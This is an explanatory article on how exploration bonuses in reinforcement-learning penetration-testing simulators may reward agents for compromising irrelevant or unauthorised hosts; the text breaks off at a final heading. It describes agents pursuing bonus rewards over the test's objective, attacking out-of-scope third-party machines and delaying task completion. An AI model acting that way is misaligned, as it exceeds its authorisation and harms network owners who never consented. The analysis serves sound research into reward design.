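# Curiosity and novelty bonuses in reinforcement-learning penetration testing, and whether they reward compromising irrelevant hosts

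## Penetration testing as a learning problem with rare rewards

A penetration test is an authorised, simulated attack on a computer network. Security specialists look for weaknesses that a real intruder could use and report them to the network's owner. The work is expensive and specialists are scarce, so many organisations test only occasionally. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to automate part of it with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent practises on simulated networks, where its attacks can't damage real systems.

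These agents usually earn a reward only for breaking into a few valuable machines, and an untrained agent can go a long time without reaching one. Some designers therefore add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching states that are new or that the agent predicted badly. The training program computes this bonus from the agent's own experience, without regard to the purpose of the test. On a computer network, a new state very often means one more machine scanned or broken into, so the bonus may teach agents to attack machines that have nothing to do with the objective. How much the bonus contributes to this behavior depends partly on what the simulator rewards without it, which varies between simulators.

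### The test and its limits

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides a typical test into five phases. In the first four, the tester discovers the hosts (the machines on the network) and the services they run, scans them for weaknesses, exploits a weakness to get into a host, and escalates from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's (root access). The fifth is a written report with advice on repairs, which simulated agents don't produce.

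Penetration testing is legal because the owner permits it, and that permission has limits. The tester and client agree beforehand on rules of engagement, which outline the networks the tester may attack, according to *Host Discovery*, a set of study notes for trainees. A supplier's server on the same network may offer the quickest way in but still be off limits because the supplier never gave permission.

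### The learning loop

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the *state* of the network, roughly the information it has about each host: whether it has found the host, whether it can reach it, which services run there and what access it holds. It then picks an *action*. *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines an action as one host paired with one operation to carry out on it. The simulator works out the result, updates the state and returns a *reward*, a single number. An *episode* is one full run, which ends when the agent reaches its goal or the step limit. Training takes at least hundreds of episodes.

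The rule by which the agent chooses its next action is its *policy*. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the rewards of an episode add up to as much as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Formally, the best policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9. At that setting a reward of 100 that lies twenty steps ahead counts as about 12 when the agent makes its choice, and one that lies fifty steps ahead counts as about half a point. The far end of a long attack barely registers in the choices at its start.

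Most studies show the agent the full state. Simon, Libin and Mees criticise this because gathering information is a large part of a tester's job. In their own simulator, an observation contains only the result of the last action, so an agent needs memory to use what it learned from an earlier scan.

What earns a reward is the designer's decision. Zhou and colleagues use the common form, the value of every host the agent has compromised minus the cost of every action it took:

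$$R = \sum_{h \in H} \mathrm{value}(h) \;-\; \sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{cost}(a)$$

$H$ is the set of compromised hosts, $A$ is the set of actions, and the costs stand for time, skill and money. Researchers call this kind of reward *extrinsic* because it comes from the task. An exploration bonus is an *intrinsic* reward, and the agent learns from the sum of the two.

Two simulators recur throughout this literature. The *Network Attack Simulator* (NASim) dates from 2019 and is the most widely adopted, according to *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rebuilt version that runs up to 80 times faster. NASim represents each exploit abstractly, as a list entry with the service and operating system it works on, its cost, its probability of success and the level of access it gives. CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft introduced in *Gamifying machine learning for stronger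 security and AI models* (2021), is similarly abstract and concentrates on how an attacker spreads from one machine to the next.

### An example network

Zhou and colleagues made their first test scenario by adding a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to attract and expose intruders, to one of NASim's ready-made networks. The network has seven subnets, which are groups of machines with firewalls between them. Two hosts are worth 100 each, the honeypot is worth −100, and every other host is worth 0. The agent starts on the internet and knows nothing about the inside of the network. It can use 12 operations on each host (five exploits, three ways to escalate privileges and four kinds of scan), and each operation subtracts between 1 and 3 from its reward. An episode ends when the agent has root access on both valuable hosts, when it attacks the honeypot, or after 2,000 steps.

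Zhou and colleagues count 17 hosts in this network, which gives 17 × 12 = 204 possible actions, but their table of host configurations has only 16 rows, covering the two valuable hosts, the honeypot, and 13 hosts worth 0. The table probably omits one host. They seem to have started from medium-multi-site, a network in NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios* with 16 hosts and no honeypot, and adding a honeypot would make 17. The table also lists no process for escalating privileges on one of the two valuable hosts, which would make root access there impossible, so its finer details may be unreliable.

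An untrained agent picks its actions more or less at random, and at most points in an attack nearly all of the 204 actions achieve nothing. Many target hosts that the agent has not found yet, or try an exploit against a service that the host does not run. If exactly one action would advance the attack, a uniformly random agent takes 204 steps on average to choose it. If that action is an exploit that works one time in five, like the least reliable one in this network, the average time to succeed rises to 1,020 steps. In practice, several actions will often help at the same point, so the actual waits are shorter. But reaching a valuable host takes a chain of such actions in the right order, such as getting into an internet-facing machine, looking around from there, and getting into the next machine, and the agent earns nothing until the last action succeeds.

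NASim's developers measured how much shorter by running a uniformly random agent 100 times on each of their benchmarks, five of which appear here.

| Benchmark | Hosts | Possible actions | Mean steps to the goal | Mean total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 3 | 18 | 108 | 92 |
| small | 8 | 72 | 502 | −470 |
| medium-multi-site | 16 | 192 | 1,061 | −1,395 |
| huge-gen | 38 | 684 | 6,304 | −6,076 |
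| pocp-2-gen | 95 | 3,515 | 17,211 | −16,871 |

On a network of 16 hosts, the rare rewards are still reachable, and the random agent usually finds both valuable machines before the limit of 2,000 steps. Learning from those rewards is hard because the agent sees two large positive rewards among a thousand small negative ones, and nothing in the sequence marks the few actions that mattered. The version with the honeypot is even harder. The honeypot runs all five services, so it offers a random agent more ways in than any other host, and breaking into it ends the episode at a loss. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a standard learning algorithm with no exploration aids never mastered this network.

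Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem, and it gets worse as the network grows. In the largest network that Zhou and colleagues generated, the agent chooses among 2,700 actions on 150 hosts, and still only two of those hosts are worth finding.

### Targets, stepping stones and the rest

Most hosts in such a network have no value of their own, but some of these still matter. *Understanding Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the NASim simulator, gives a small example. One server faces the internet, and behind it are a second server in its own subnet and three user machines in another. The agent has to gain root access on the second server and the third user machine, each worth 1,000.

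Those two are the *target hosts*, whose compromise is the objective of the test. The internet-facing server is a *stepping-stone host*, which is not a target itself but must be compromised to reach one. The first two user machines are *off-objective hosts*, neither targets nor needed to reach a target, as long as the firewalls let the agent go straight from the first server to the third user machine. If the firewalls blocked that path, one of these machines could become a stepping stone. A host's category also depends on the route the agent takes. If two routes lead to the same target, only the hosts on the route taken are stepping stones, and any additional hosts the agent compromises on the other route are off-objective.

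An *out-of-scope host* is one that the test's authorisation forbids the agent to touch, whether or not it would help. Suppose that a hosting company owns the internet-facing server in this example and has not agreed to the test. The server is then out of scope, although every attack from the internet has to go through it. An agent that breaks into it attacks a third party, even while following the shortest route to a target. The first user machine is off-objective but in scope, because the client owns it and has given permission. Breaking into it wastes effort and carries some risk of disrupting a working computer.

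An agent *touches* a host by directing any action at it, including a scan, and *compromises* a host by gaining user or administrator access. Touching some off-objective hosts is hard to avoid, because an agent that does not know where the targets are has to examine a host to rule it out. Compromising an off-objective host is harder to justify. If the host is out of scope, the authorisation forbids even a scan.

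NASim's scenario file, described in *Creating Custom Scenarios*, has entries for targets, exploits, costs and firewalls, but none for marking hosts as out of scope. The nearest substitute is a negative host value, which the developers suggest for honeypots. The agent receives that penalty only if it compromises the host, and scanning the host has the same cost as scanning any other.

### What the environment already pays for

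In the first scenario of Zhou and colleagues, an off-objective host earns the agent nothing, and every action against it reduces the agent's total reward. Any net gain from attacking such hosts would therefore have to come from a bonus. Many other environments are set up differently.

In NASim, an agent can collect reward for irrelevant hosts even without a curiosity or novelty bonus. NASim's *Scenario Generator*, which builds networks of a chosen size, by default gives a reward of 1 for each host discovered, 1 for each non-sensitive host compromised and 10 for each target, and subtracts 1 for every action. A subnet scan that finds four new hosts therefore earns a net reward of 3, whatever those hosts are for. Compromising a non-sensitive host earns a net reward of 0 at best, and less if the agent had to scan it first, unless the host lets the agent discover others. The random agent's scores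 are consistent with this. On medium-gen, a generated benchmark with 16 hosts, it took 1,003 steps on average and ended with a total of −789. If each step subtracted 1, the agent collected about 214 points in rewards, and if the two targets were worth 100 each, as in NASim's hand-written tutorial example, about 14 of those points came from something other than the targets.

The designer writes a discovery reward of this sort into the task, and discovering a given host earns the same reward in the last episode of training as in the first. An exploration bonus depends instead on what a particular agent has already seen. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment because either could lead an agent to spend time on irrelevant hosts. Zhou and colleagues made their three larger networks with NASim's generator and do not report whether they kept its default rewards, so it is unclear whether an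 agent with no bonus would have earned anything from irrelevant hosts in those networks.

Built-in rewards for intermediate steps are common, and their sizes vary. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues give 1 for a discovery, as a "mild incentive for exploration", and 50 for a sensitive host. *CyGym* (2025), a simulator that pits an attacker against a defender, also rewards the attacker for probes that find new devices. In CyberBattleSim, the reward depends on the type of action, its result and the value of the machine, according to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023). Critical machines carry the highest rewards, and *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of 100 for a domain controller, the server that manages a company's user accounts. Simulators for defensive agents also use intermediate rewards. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence*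 (2026) describes the reward functions of several popular ones as heavily shaped, meaning that designers have added many small intermediate rewards and penalties.

Whether a reward for ordinary hosts makes them worth attacking depends on the penalties for the actions required. Simon, Libin and Mees set the reward at 5 for an ordinary host and 100 for a sensitive one, and subtract 3 for an exploit and 3 for a privilege escalation. Under their reward equation, the agent receives the 5 only if the escalation succeeds. An agent with no access to an ordinary host therefore incurs at least 6 in penalties to gain 5. But an agent that already has user access, perhaps because it needed the host as a stepping stone, can escalate for a net gain of 2, even if the attack doesn't require root access on that machine. These figures leave out failed attempts (one in ten in their simulator) and anything the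 agent gains by discovering more hosts from its new position.

In some environments, every host is part of the objective. C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function*, the documentation of an extension of CyberBattleSim, describes a goal named Control, in which the agent should take over as many machines as possible. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), the attacker's goal steps consist of reading and changing data on each host in the network. The attacker should also avoid steps it does not need, and the reward function gives a penalty of 1 for each unrewarded step. An agent that breaks into every host in these environments is pursuing its assigned goal, so its behaviour provides little evidence about how agents treat irrelevant hosts.

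NetSecGame is at the other extreme. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) used this simulator to train agents to find a server that holds certain data, get into it and send the data out. An agent gets 100 points for success and loses 1 for each step, 10 for a failed action and 5 for a false positive. It gets nothing for discovering or taking over a host, so attacking an off-objective host can only lower its score.

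For one of their agents, though, Ondřej and colleagues found the rewards too sparse, so they added an intrinsic term of 50 points for each action that changes the state and minus 50 for each that does not, then divided the total by ten. The state in NetSecGame includes the hosts that the agent knows and those it controls. Under the modified reward, taking over any new machine earns about a third as much as the final theft of the data, whether or not the machine lies on the way to that data.

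## Count-based bonuses and what they count in a network

Under the modified reward that Ondřej and colleagues used, a change of state earns the agent the same 50 points however often it has made that change before. A count-based bonus shrinks with repetition. The training program keeps a tally of how often the agent has met each state, or taken each action there, and adds a bonus that is large while the tally is low. At every step the agent learns from the total

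$$\bar{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha\, b(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the extrinsic reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $b$ is the bonus, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the designer picks. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent learns from the task alone, and with a very large $\alpha$ the task hardly matters. The notation is that of Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, who compared several such bonuses on game tasks.

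### Why the bonus follows a square root

The classical bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the count and $\beta$ is a constant. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built it into an algorithm called MBIE-EB. The agent keeps a table of what has happened so far and gives every action in every state the value

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

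Here $\hat{R}$ is the average reward the action has brought, $\hat{T}$ is how often it has led to each next state $s'$, and $n(s,a)$ is how many times the agent has tried it. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Since $\tilde{Q}$ appears on both sides of the equation, a rarely tried action also raises the value of the actions that lead towards it, so the agent will plan several steps ahead to reach it.

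The square root comes from statistics. Suppose the unknown quantity is how often an exploit works. After $n$ independent attempts, the observed success rate lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, that is 0.14 after 100 attempts and 0.07 after 400, so halving the uncertainty takes four times the experience. A bonus in proportion to this margin values each action at about the best that the evidence still allows.

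Strehl and Littman proved that this optimism works in any problem with a finite list of states and actions. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on all but a limited number of steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Leaving out logarithms, the number of exceptions grows no faster than

$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The proof rests on the fact that the bonus keeps the agent's estimates at or above the true values. At any moment, then, the agent is either acting almost optimally or has a fair chance of running into an action it has tried too few times to know. Each action stops being unknown after a fixed number of tries, so the agent can only spend so many steps in this second condition. The theorem puts no limit on when those steps occur, and some may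 come very late if a part of the environment is hard to reach.

A bonus that shrinks faster would lose the guarantee. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no algorithm can have it if its bonus stays below $\beta/n$, because the agent stops trying unfamiliar actions too early.

### Counting when states hardly ever repeat

A table of visit counts is little use if the agent never sees the same state twice. Two video game frames that differ by a few pixels can count as separate states, each seen once. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate counts so that similar states share them.

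Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived one from a density model, a program that assigns each possible state a probability based on the states so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a state before the agent meets it and $\rho'$ the probability straight after. If the model behaved like a table of counts, these would be $\hat{N}/\hat{n}$ and $(\hat{N}+1)/(\hat{n}+1)$, where $\hat{N}$ is the state's count and $\hat{n}$ the total. Solving for $\hat{N}$ gives the *pseudo-count*:

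$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

A state whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297 has a pseudo-count of 2, the same as a state seen twice in 100 steps. Bellemare and colleagues tried the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true count. It also rose slightly while the chicken stayed at the start, because the screen looks similar whether the chicken is at the start or on the far side. On Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, the bonus helped an agent reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

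Density models are awkward to use because they must produce proper probabilities, raise a state's probability each time the agent encounters it, and update exactly once per visit. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the original simple image model with a stronger neural one, which was subject to similar restrictions.

In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) used a simpler method, hashing each state into a short binary code and counting how often each code appeared. To get a code of $k$ bits, the program multiplies the state's list of numbers by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the $k$ resulting numbers. Similar states tend to get the same code, and a larger $k$ separates them more finely. On several robot-control tasks with sparse rewards, agents with this bonus reached the goal, while the same learning algorithm without a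 bonus failed completely.

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate visit counts without density models or hand-picked codes. Each time the agent meets a state, the program flips a coin and records +1 or −1. After one visit, the square of the average is 1. After two visits, the average is equally likely to be 0 or ±1, so its square is 1/2 on average. After $n$ visits, the expected square is $1/n$, and the square root of that, $1/\sqrt{n}$, is the classical bonus. A neural network learns to predict the flips from the state. Because the flips are random, its best prediction is the average for that state, and it gives similar outputs for similar states. In practice, the program flips many coins per visit to reduce the noise. Lobel and colleagues recovered the true counts in two small visual environments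 where earlier estimators could not. They also point out that bonuses based on prediction error lack the guarantees that counts have in highly random environments.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 applied these estimators to language models with few changes. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses coin flips to count prompt-response pairs, and *CDE* (2025) uses hash codes. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces exact counts with coin flips because nearly every internal representation of a text may be unique. *Count Counts* (2025) includes a precaution that bears more directly on the problem of irrelevant hosts. A bonus at every step would encourage aimless exploration, so the method passes the bonus through three filters and scales it so that it doesn't overpower the outcome reward.

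*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that an agent can maximise a pseudo-count bonus by avoiding its most informative action. In the paper's example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display, or press buttons that make the display show random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. The agent learns nothing from the display, but it gets more varied observations. Over 64 steps, playing with the display earns a total bonus of about 24, while inspecting the machine earns at most about 16. In any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

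This result describes the best-scoring policy, which an agent in training may not find. It also requires a finite run, since over an endless one the total bonus is infinite whatever the agent does. Still, an agent attacking a network can face a similar choice. A scan that would show where the target is changes the state once, while compromising a series of computers on an office subnet changes it many times.

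### Hosts, operations and whole networks

To use any of these methods on a network, the designer has to choose what the program counts. It could count compromises of each host, uses of each operation on each host, or visits to each state of the whole network. This choice greatly affects how long the agent can keep earning a bonus from irrelevant hosts.

The example network has 13 worthless hosts, with 12 operations on each. For simplicity, the table assumes that none of these hosts is a stepping stone. It also assumes that the count runs over all of training and includes the current visit, so a first visit earns $\beta$.

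| What the program counts | Counters needed | What earns the full bonus | Bonus for compromising one host the 100th time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises of each host | 13 | The first compromise of a host | $\beta/10$ |
| Each operation on each host | 156 | The first use of an operation on a host, successful or not | $\beta/10$ or less, with the same exploit each time |
| States of the whole network | Up to 8,192 | The first time a combination of compromised hosts occurs | Up to $\beta$ |

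With one counter per host, a host's bonus shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with it, regardless of what else the agent has compromised. Counting operations rewards the agent more for acting on hosts than for compromising them. The agent earns a bonus for trying an exploit against a service the host doesn't run, and one round of all 12 operations on a worthless host earns $12\beta$. Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018), in *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, faced the same problem in games where most typed commands do nothing. They counted only what the agent observed, because counting commands as well would have rewarded it for typing invalid ones. Tang and colleagues found no significant gain from counting actions along with states, perhaps because their agents already acted randomly enough to try most actions in a new state.

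Whole-state counts instead track how often each combination of compromised hosts has occurred. Each of the 13 hosts is either compromised or not, which gives $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations, and any given host is compromised in half of them. Suppose the agent has compromised a certain office computer 100 times, always before any other host. If it now compromises three other hosts first and then that computer, the resulting combination may be new. If so, the agent earns the full bonus for compromising the computer again.

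This can continue for a long time. In NASim a host stays compromised until the episode ends, so an episode passes through at most one combination of each size. There are 1,716 combinations of exactly six hosts, so even an agent that never repeated one would need at least 1,716 episodes to reach them all. By then, a per-host counter would have cut the bonus for a host compromised in every episode to about $\beta/41$. Zhou and colleagues report that their two improved agents, which had a curiosity bonus instead of a count, converged on the example network after about 600 and 1,000 episodes. At that point, a whole-state count could still have been giving the full bonus for new combinations of previously compromised hosts.

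The actual state records more than which hosts are compromised. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early version of NASim in which the state also marks each service on each machine as present, absent or unknown. The number of states therefore grows as $3^{|E||M|}$ for $|E|$ services and $|M|$ machines. With 5 services and 17 machines, that is about $4 \times 10^{40}$. This figure covers every possible configuration of the machines. A single fixed network has far fewer states, because a scan can only change "unknown" to whichever of "present" or "absent" is true. If one scan reveals all of a host's services, as in that version, each host is either scanned or not and either compromised or not, so thirteen hosts give $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, combinations.

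Numbers this large also make Strehl and Littman's guarantee of little practical use. Even with only the 8,192 combinations of compromised hosts, 204 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression for the number of exceptions comes to about $10^{19}$ steps. An agent may learn far faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Firewalls rule out some combinations, because an agent can't compromise a host before it can reach it. How many they rule out depends on the layout. If the 13 hosts formed a single chain, each reachable only from the one before, just 14 combinations would be possible. NASim's generated networks are much more open. The 2019 generator puts user machines in subnets of at most five, arranged as a tree, and allows all traffic between neighbouring user subnets. A network of 15 machines has 13 user machines, one of them a target.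 Suppose they sit in a first subnet of five, with subnets of five and three behind it, and that each runs a service the agent can exploit. The agent has to compromise a machine in the first subnet before it can attack the other two subnets, which leaves 7,937 of the 8,192 combinations. Even if the firewall exposes just one machine in the first subnet to attack from outside, 4,097 remain.

In such a network, generalising across states shortens the process much more than firewalls do. If a density model treats the 13 hosts as independent, and each has been compromised in half of the 1,300 states seen so far, a combination that has never occurred already has a pseudo-count of about 100. The agent then earns a tenth of the bonus that an exact count would give it. With hashing, the effect depends on the length of the code. If the 13 hosts make up the whole state, coded as +1 or −1, compromising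 one more host leaves a 4-bit code unchanged about 45% of the time and a 32-bit code only 0.2% of the time. Two count-based bonuses could therefore reward an agent very differently for returning to the same irrelevant host.

Early in training, an agent takes many actions that fail and leave the network unchanged. With whole-state counts, each failure raises the count of the current state, so the bonus for staying there shrinks. Any action that changes the state becomes more attractive by comparison, whether or not it brings the agent closer to the target.

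### Lifetime and episodic counts

The counts so far cover the agent's whole training, which *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) describes as the standard arrangement. They give a *lifetime* bonus. An *episodic* bonus uses counts that return to zero at the start of every episode. In the comparison by Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, the two are

$$b_{\text{lifetime}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(\psi(s))}}, \qquad b_{\text{episodic}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N_e(\psi(s)) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

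where $\psi(s)$ is the feature that the program counts, such as the agent's position, $N$ is its count over all of training, and $N_e$ is its count in the current episode.

An episodic bonus rewards compromising the same irrelevant host again in every episode. Suppose an agent compromises one such host once in each of 1,000 episodes. With a lifetime count per host, it receives about $62\beta$ in all, and only $0.03\beta$ in the last episode. With an episodic count, it receives $\beta$ every time, or $1{,}000\beta$ in all. Counting whole states instead of hosts doesn't help, because hosts stay compromised and so every new compromise produces a state that is new to the episode. Whether $\beta$ is large enough to make compromising the host worthwhile depends on the action penalties and on what the agent gives up to do it.

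Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu describe a case where this repetition does harm. Several corridors lead away from the start, only one has a reward at its end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. The episodic bonus is the same for every corridor, so the agent has no reason to leave a dead end for another corridor. A lifetime bonus shrinks in corridors the agent has already walked, so the agent tries the others. On a game map with a similar layout, agents with the lifetime bonus scored 0.96 on average and agents with the episodic bonus 0.10, with very uneven results between runs.

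In another task, the agent has to cross several rooms without touching lava, and the ranking depended on how many maps it trained on. On a single map, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 and the episodic bonus 0.83. With ten maps, the lifetime bonus scored 0.02 and the episodic bonus 0.78. With a new map in every episode, the lifetime bonus scored 0.00 and the episodic bonus 0.87. A position that the agent has visited often on one map may be unexplored on the next, but the lifetime count still includes the earlier visits, which lowers the bonus there.

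The same would happen with host addresses. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues redesigned NASim so that agents can train on many generated networks and learn to handle unfamiliar ones. The third machine in the second subnet may be a target in one of these networks and irrelevant in the next, so a lifetime count for that address means very little. An episodic count avoids this problem and may therefore suit training general-purpose agents, but it also means that irrelevant hosts never lose their bonus.

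A lifetime count can work across changing environments if it counts something that means the same thing in each of them. When Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 on the lava task even with a new map every time, against 0.59 for the episodic bonus. In a network, the bonus might count kinds of host, defined for example by operating system and set of services. The agent would then receive only a small bonus for compromising its fiftieth nearly identical office computer, even on a network it had never seen.

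An episodic count can be useless if it counts the wrong feature. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested a leading exploration method on games whose observations included a clock. The clock made every observation unique, so every step earned the bonus and the agent failed completely. Counting positions instead solved one of two tasks, and counting messages solved the other. A step counter or time-stamped log would also make each of a network agent's observations unique, so the agent would earn as much for repeating a useless scan as for finding a new subnet.

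Yuan and colleagues tested both kinds of count in an environment that resembles a network with irrelevant hosts. Their agents had to find a coin at the end of a chain of rooms, and in the hardest games every room along the way had two dead ends attached. The lifetime bonus, set at $\beta/n^{1/3}$, helped less as the games got harder, while the episodic bonus remained very helpful. After training on 500 hard games with the episodic bonus, one agent found the coin almost every time in games it had never seen, with the counting switched off. It had learned to try each room's exits in anticlockwise order and to turn back at dead ends. It therefore kept entering dead ends after they stopped earning it a bonus, although without a map it had to try some of them to find the way.

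Designers can also multiply the two bonuses. The agent then earns a bonus for a host at most once per episode, and the bonus shrinks in later episodes as the lifetime count rises. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu found such products more reliable than either bonus alone across a set of tasks that included both repeated and changing maps. However, some training programs divide the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep its scale steady. This divisor shrinks along with the bonuses, which can restore part of the reward for hosts that the agent has compromised many times.

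## Curiosity bonuses and what surprises an agent in a network

A curiosity bonus depends on how far an observation differs from what a model predicted. The model is trained on the agent's own experience, so its predictions improve in familiar situations and the bonus there shrinks, without the tally that a count-based bonus uses. The bonus can also be small in a new situation that closely resembles old ones. But some events stay unpredictable however often they happen, and the outcome of an exploit on a simulated network is usually one of them.

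### The intrinsic curiosity module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) built a widely used version, the intrinsic curiosity module, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. A simpler model that predicts every pixel of the next video frame will always do badly on leaves moving in a breeze, so the agent would keep earning a bonus for watching them. To avoid this, the module predicts a short list of learned features instead.

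At each step, a neural network called the encoder turns the observations before and after the action, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, into two lists of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$. An *inverse model* takes both lists and predicts which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to make this prediction accurate, so the encoder learns to keep whatever gives the action away. It has no reason to keep the leaves. A *forward model* then takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

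$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. In an attack simulator with no defender and no other users, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the features have no unrelated changes to leave out. The agent can act on irrelevant hosts just as it can on targets. The curiosity module filters out what the agent can't influence, which has little to do with the objective of the test.

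The bonus does help in games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the end. Agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without one never found it. Agents trained on curiosity alone also outscored random play in about 75% of the Atari games tested, but did worse than random play in a few. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put rewards where a curious player will go. Office networks aren't designed that way, so results from games may overstate how often curiosity leads an attacking agent to its targets.

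### Random network distillation

Another bonus does without predicting the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. One of them, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ with no particular meaning. The other, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers for the observations that the agent has met. The bonus is the disagreement between them:

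$$r^i_t = \left\lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

Neural networks are usually more accurate on inputs like those they trained on, so a large disagreement suggests an unfamiliar observation. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of the digit. On Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this bonus scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus.

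The method's rescaling of observations would affect how much a compromise stands out on a network. The program subtracts each entry's running average, divides by its running standard deviation, and cuts off values beyond 5. Suppose an entry is 1 when the agent has compromised a particular host and 0 otherwise. If the host is compromised half the time, the rescaled entry moves from −1 to 1 on a compromise. If it is compromised in one step out of 26, the entry moves from −0.2 to 5, which is 2.6 times as far. The rescaling therefore makes a rarely compromised host stand out more, whether or not that host is relevant to the test.

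Burda and colleagues found that agents explored more when their expected future bonuses carried over from one game to the next. In the example network, finishing the test ends the episode. If expected bonuses stop there, the agent has a reason to delay finishing, because it would lose the bonuses it could still earn from other hosts. Carrying bonuses over largely removes that reason, but it also means that breaking into the honeypot no longer cuts off future bonuses, so only the task's own rewards and penalties discourage it.

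### One scan and one exploit

Suppose that no route to a target needs an ordinary host in the example network, a Windows machine worth 0 that runs one of the five services. In Zhou and colleagues' configuration, scans always succeed, and the exploit for this service works half the time and gives root access at once. Suppose also that the observation describes each host in 0s and 1s, with one entry for each service and others for whether the agent has discovered the host, compromised it or gained root access. Each entry stays 0 until the agent learns or achieves what that entry records.

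| Action on the host | Entries that change from 0 to 1 | Source of the curiosity module's bonus | Source of the random-network bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service scan | The service that the host runs | Error in predicting which service would appear | An unfamiliar observation with that service marked |
| Exploit that succeeds | Compromised, root access | Error in predicting the two access entries | An unfamiliar observation with the host compromised |
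| Exploit that fails | None | Error from having given success some chance | Very little, because the observation is the same as before |

For simplicity, the forward model in this example predicts the entries themselves instead of encoded features, and the factor $\eta/2$ is left out. Early in training, the model might predict that a scan changes nothing, which gives an error of 1 when the service appears. The host runs the same service in every episode, so the model eventually predicts the result exactly and the bonus for the scan falls to zero.

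A real encoder would probably keep these entries, because the inverse model needs them to identify the action. A service entry switching on is the best evidence that the agent has just scanned this host, and the access entries are the best evidence of a successful exploit.

With random network distillation, the predictor receives an observation covering all the hosts, so the bonus for compromising one host depends partly on which others the agent has already compromised. The same is true of whole-state counts.

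### Noisy televisions and unreliable exploits

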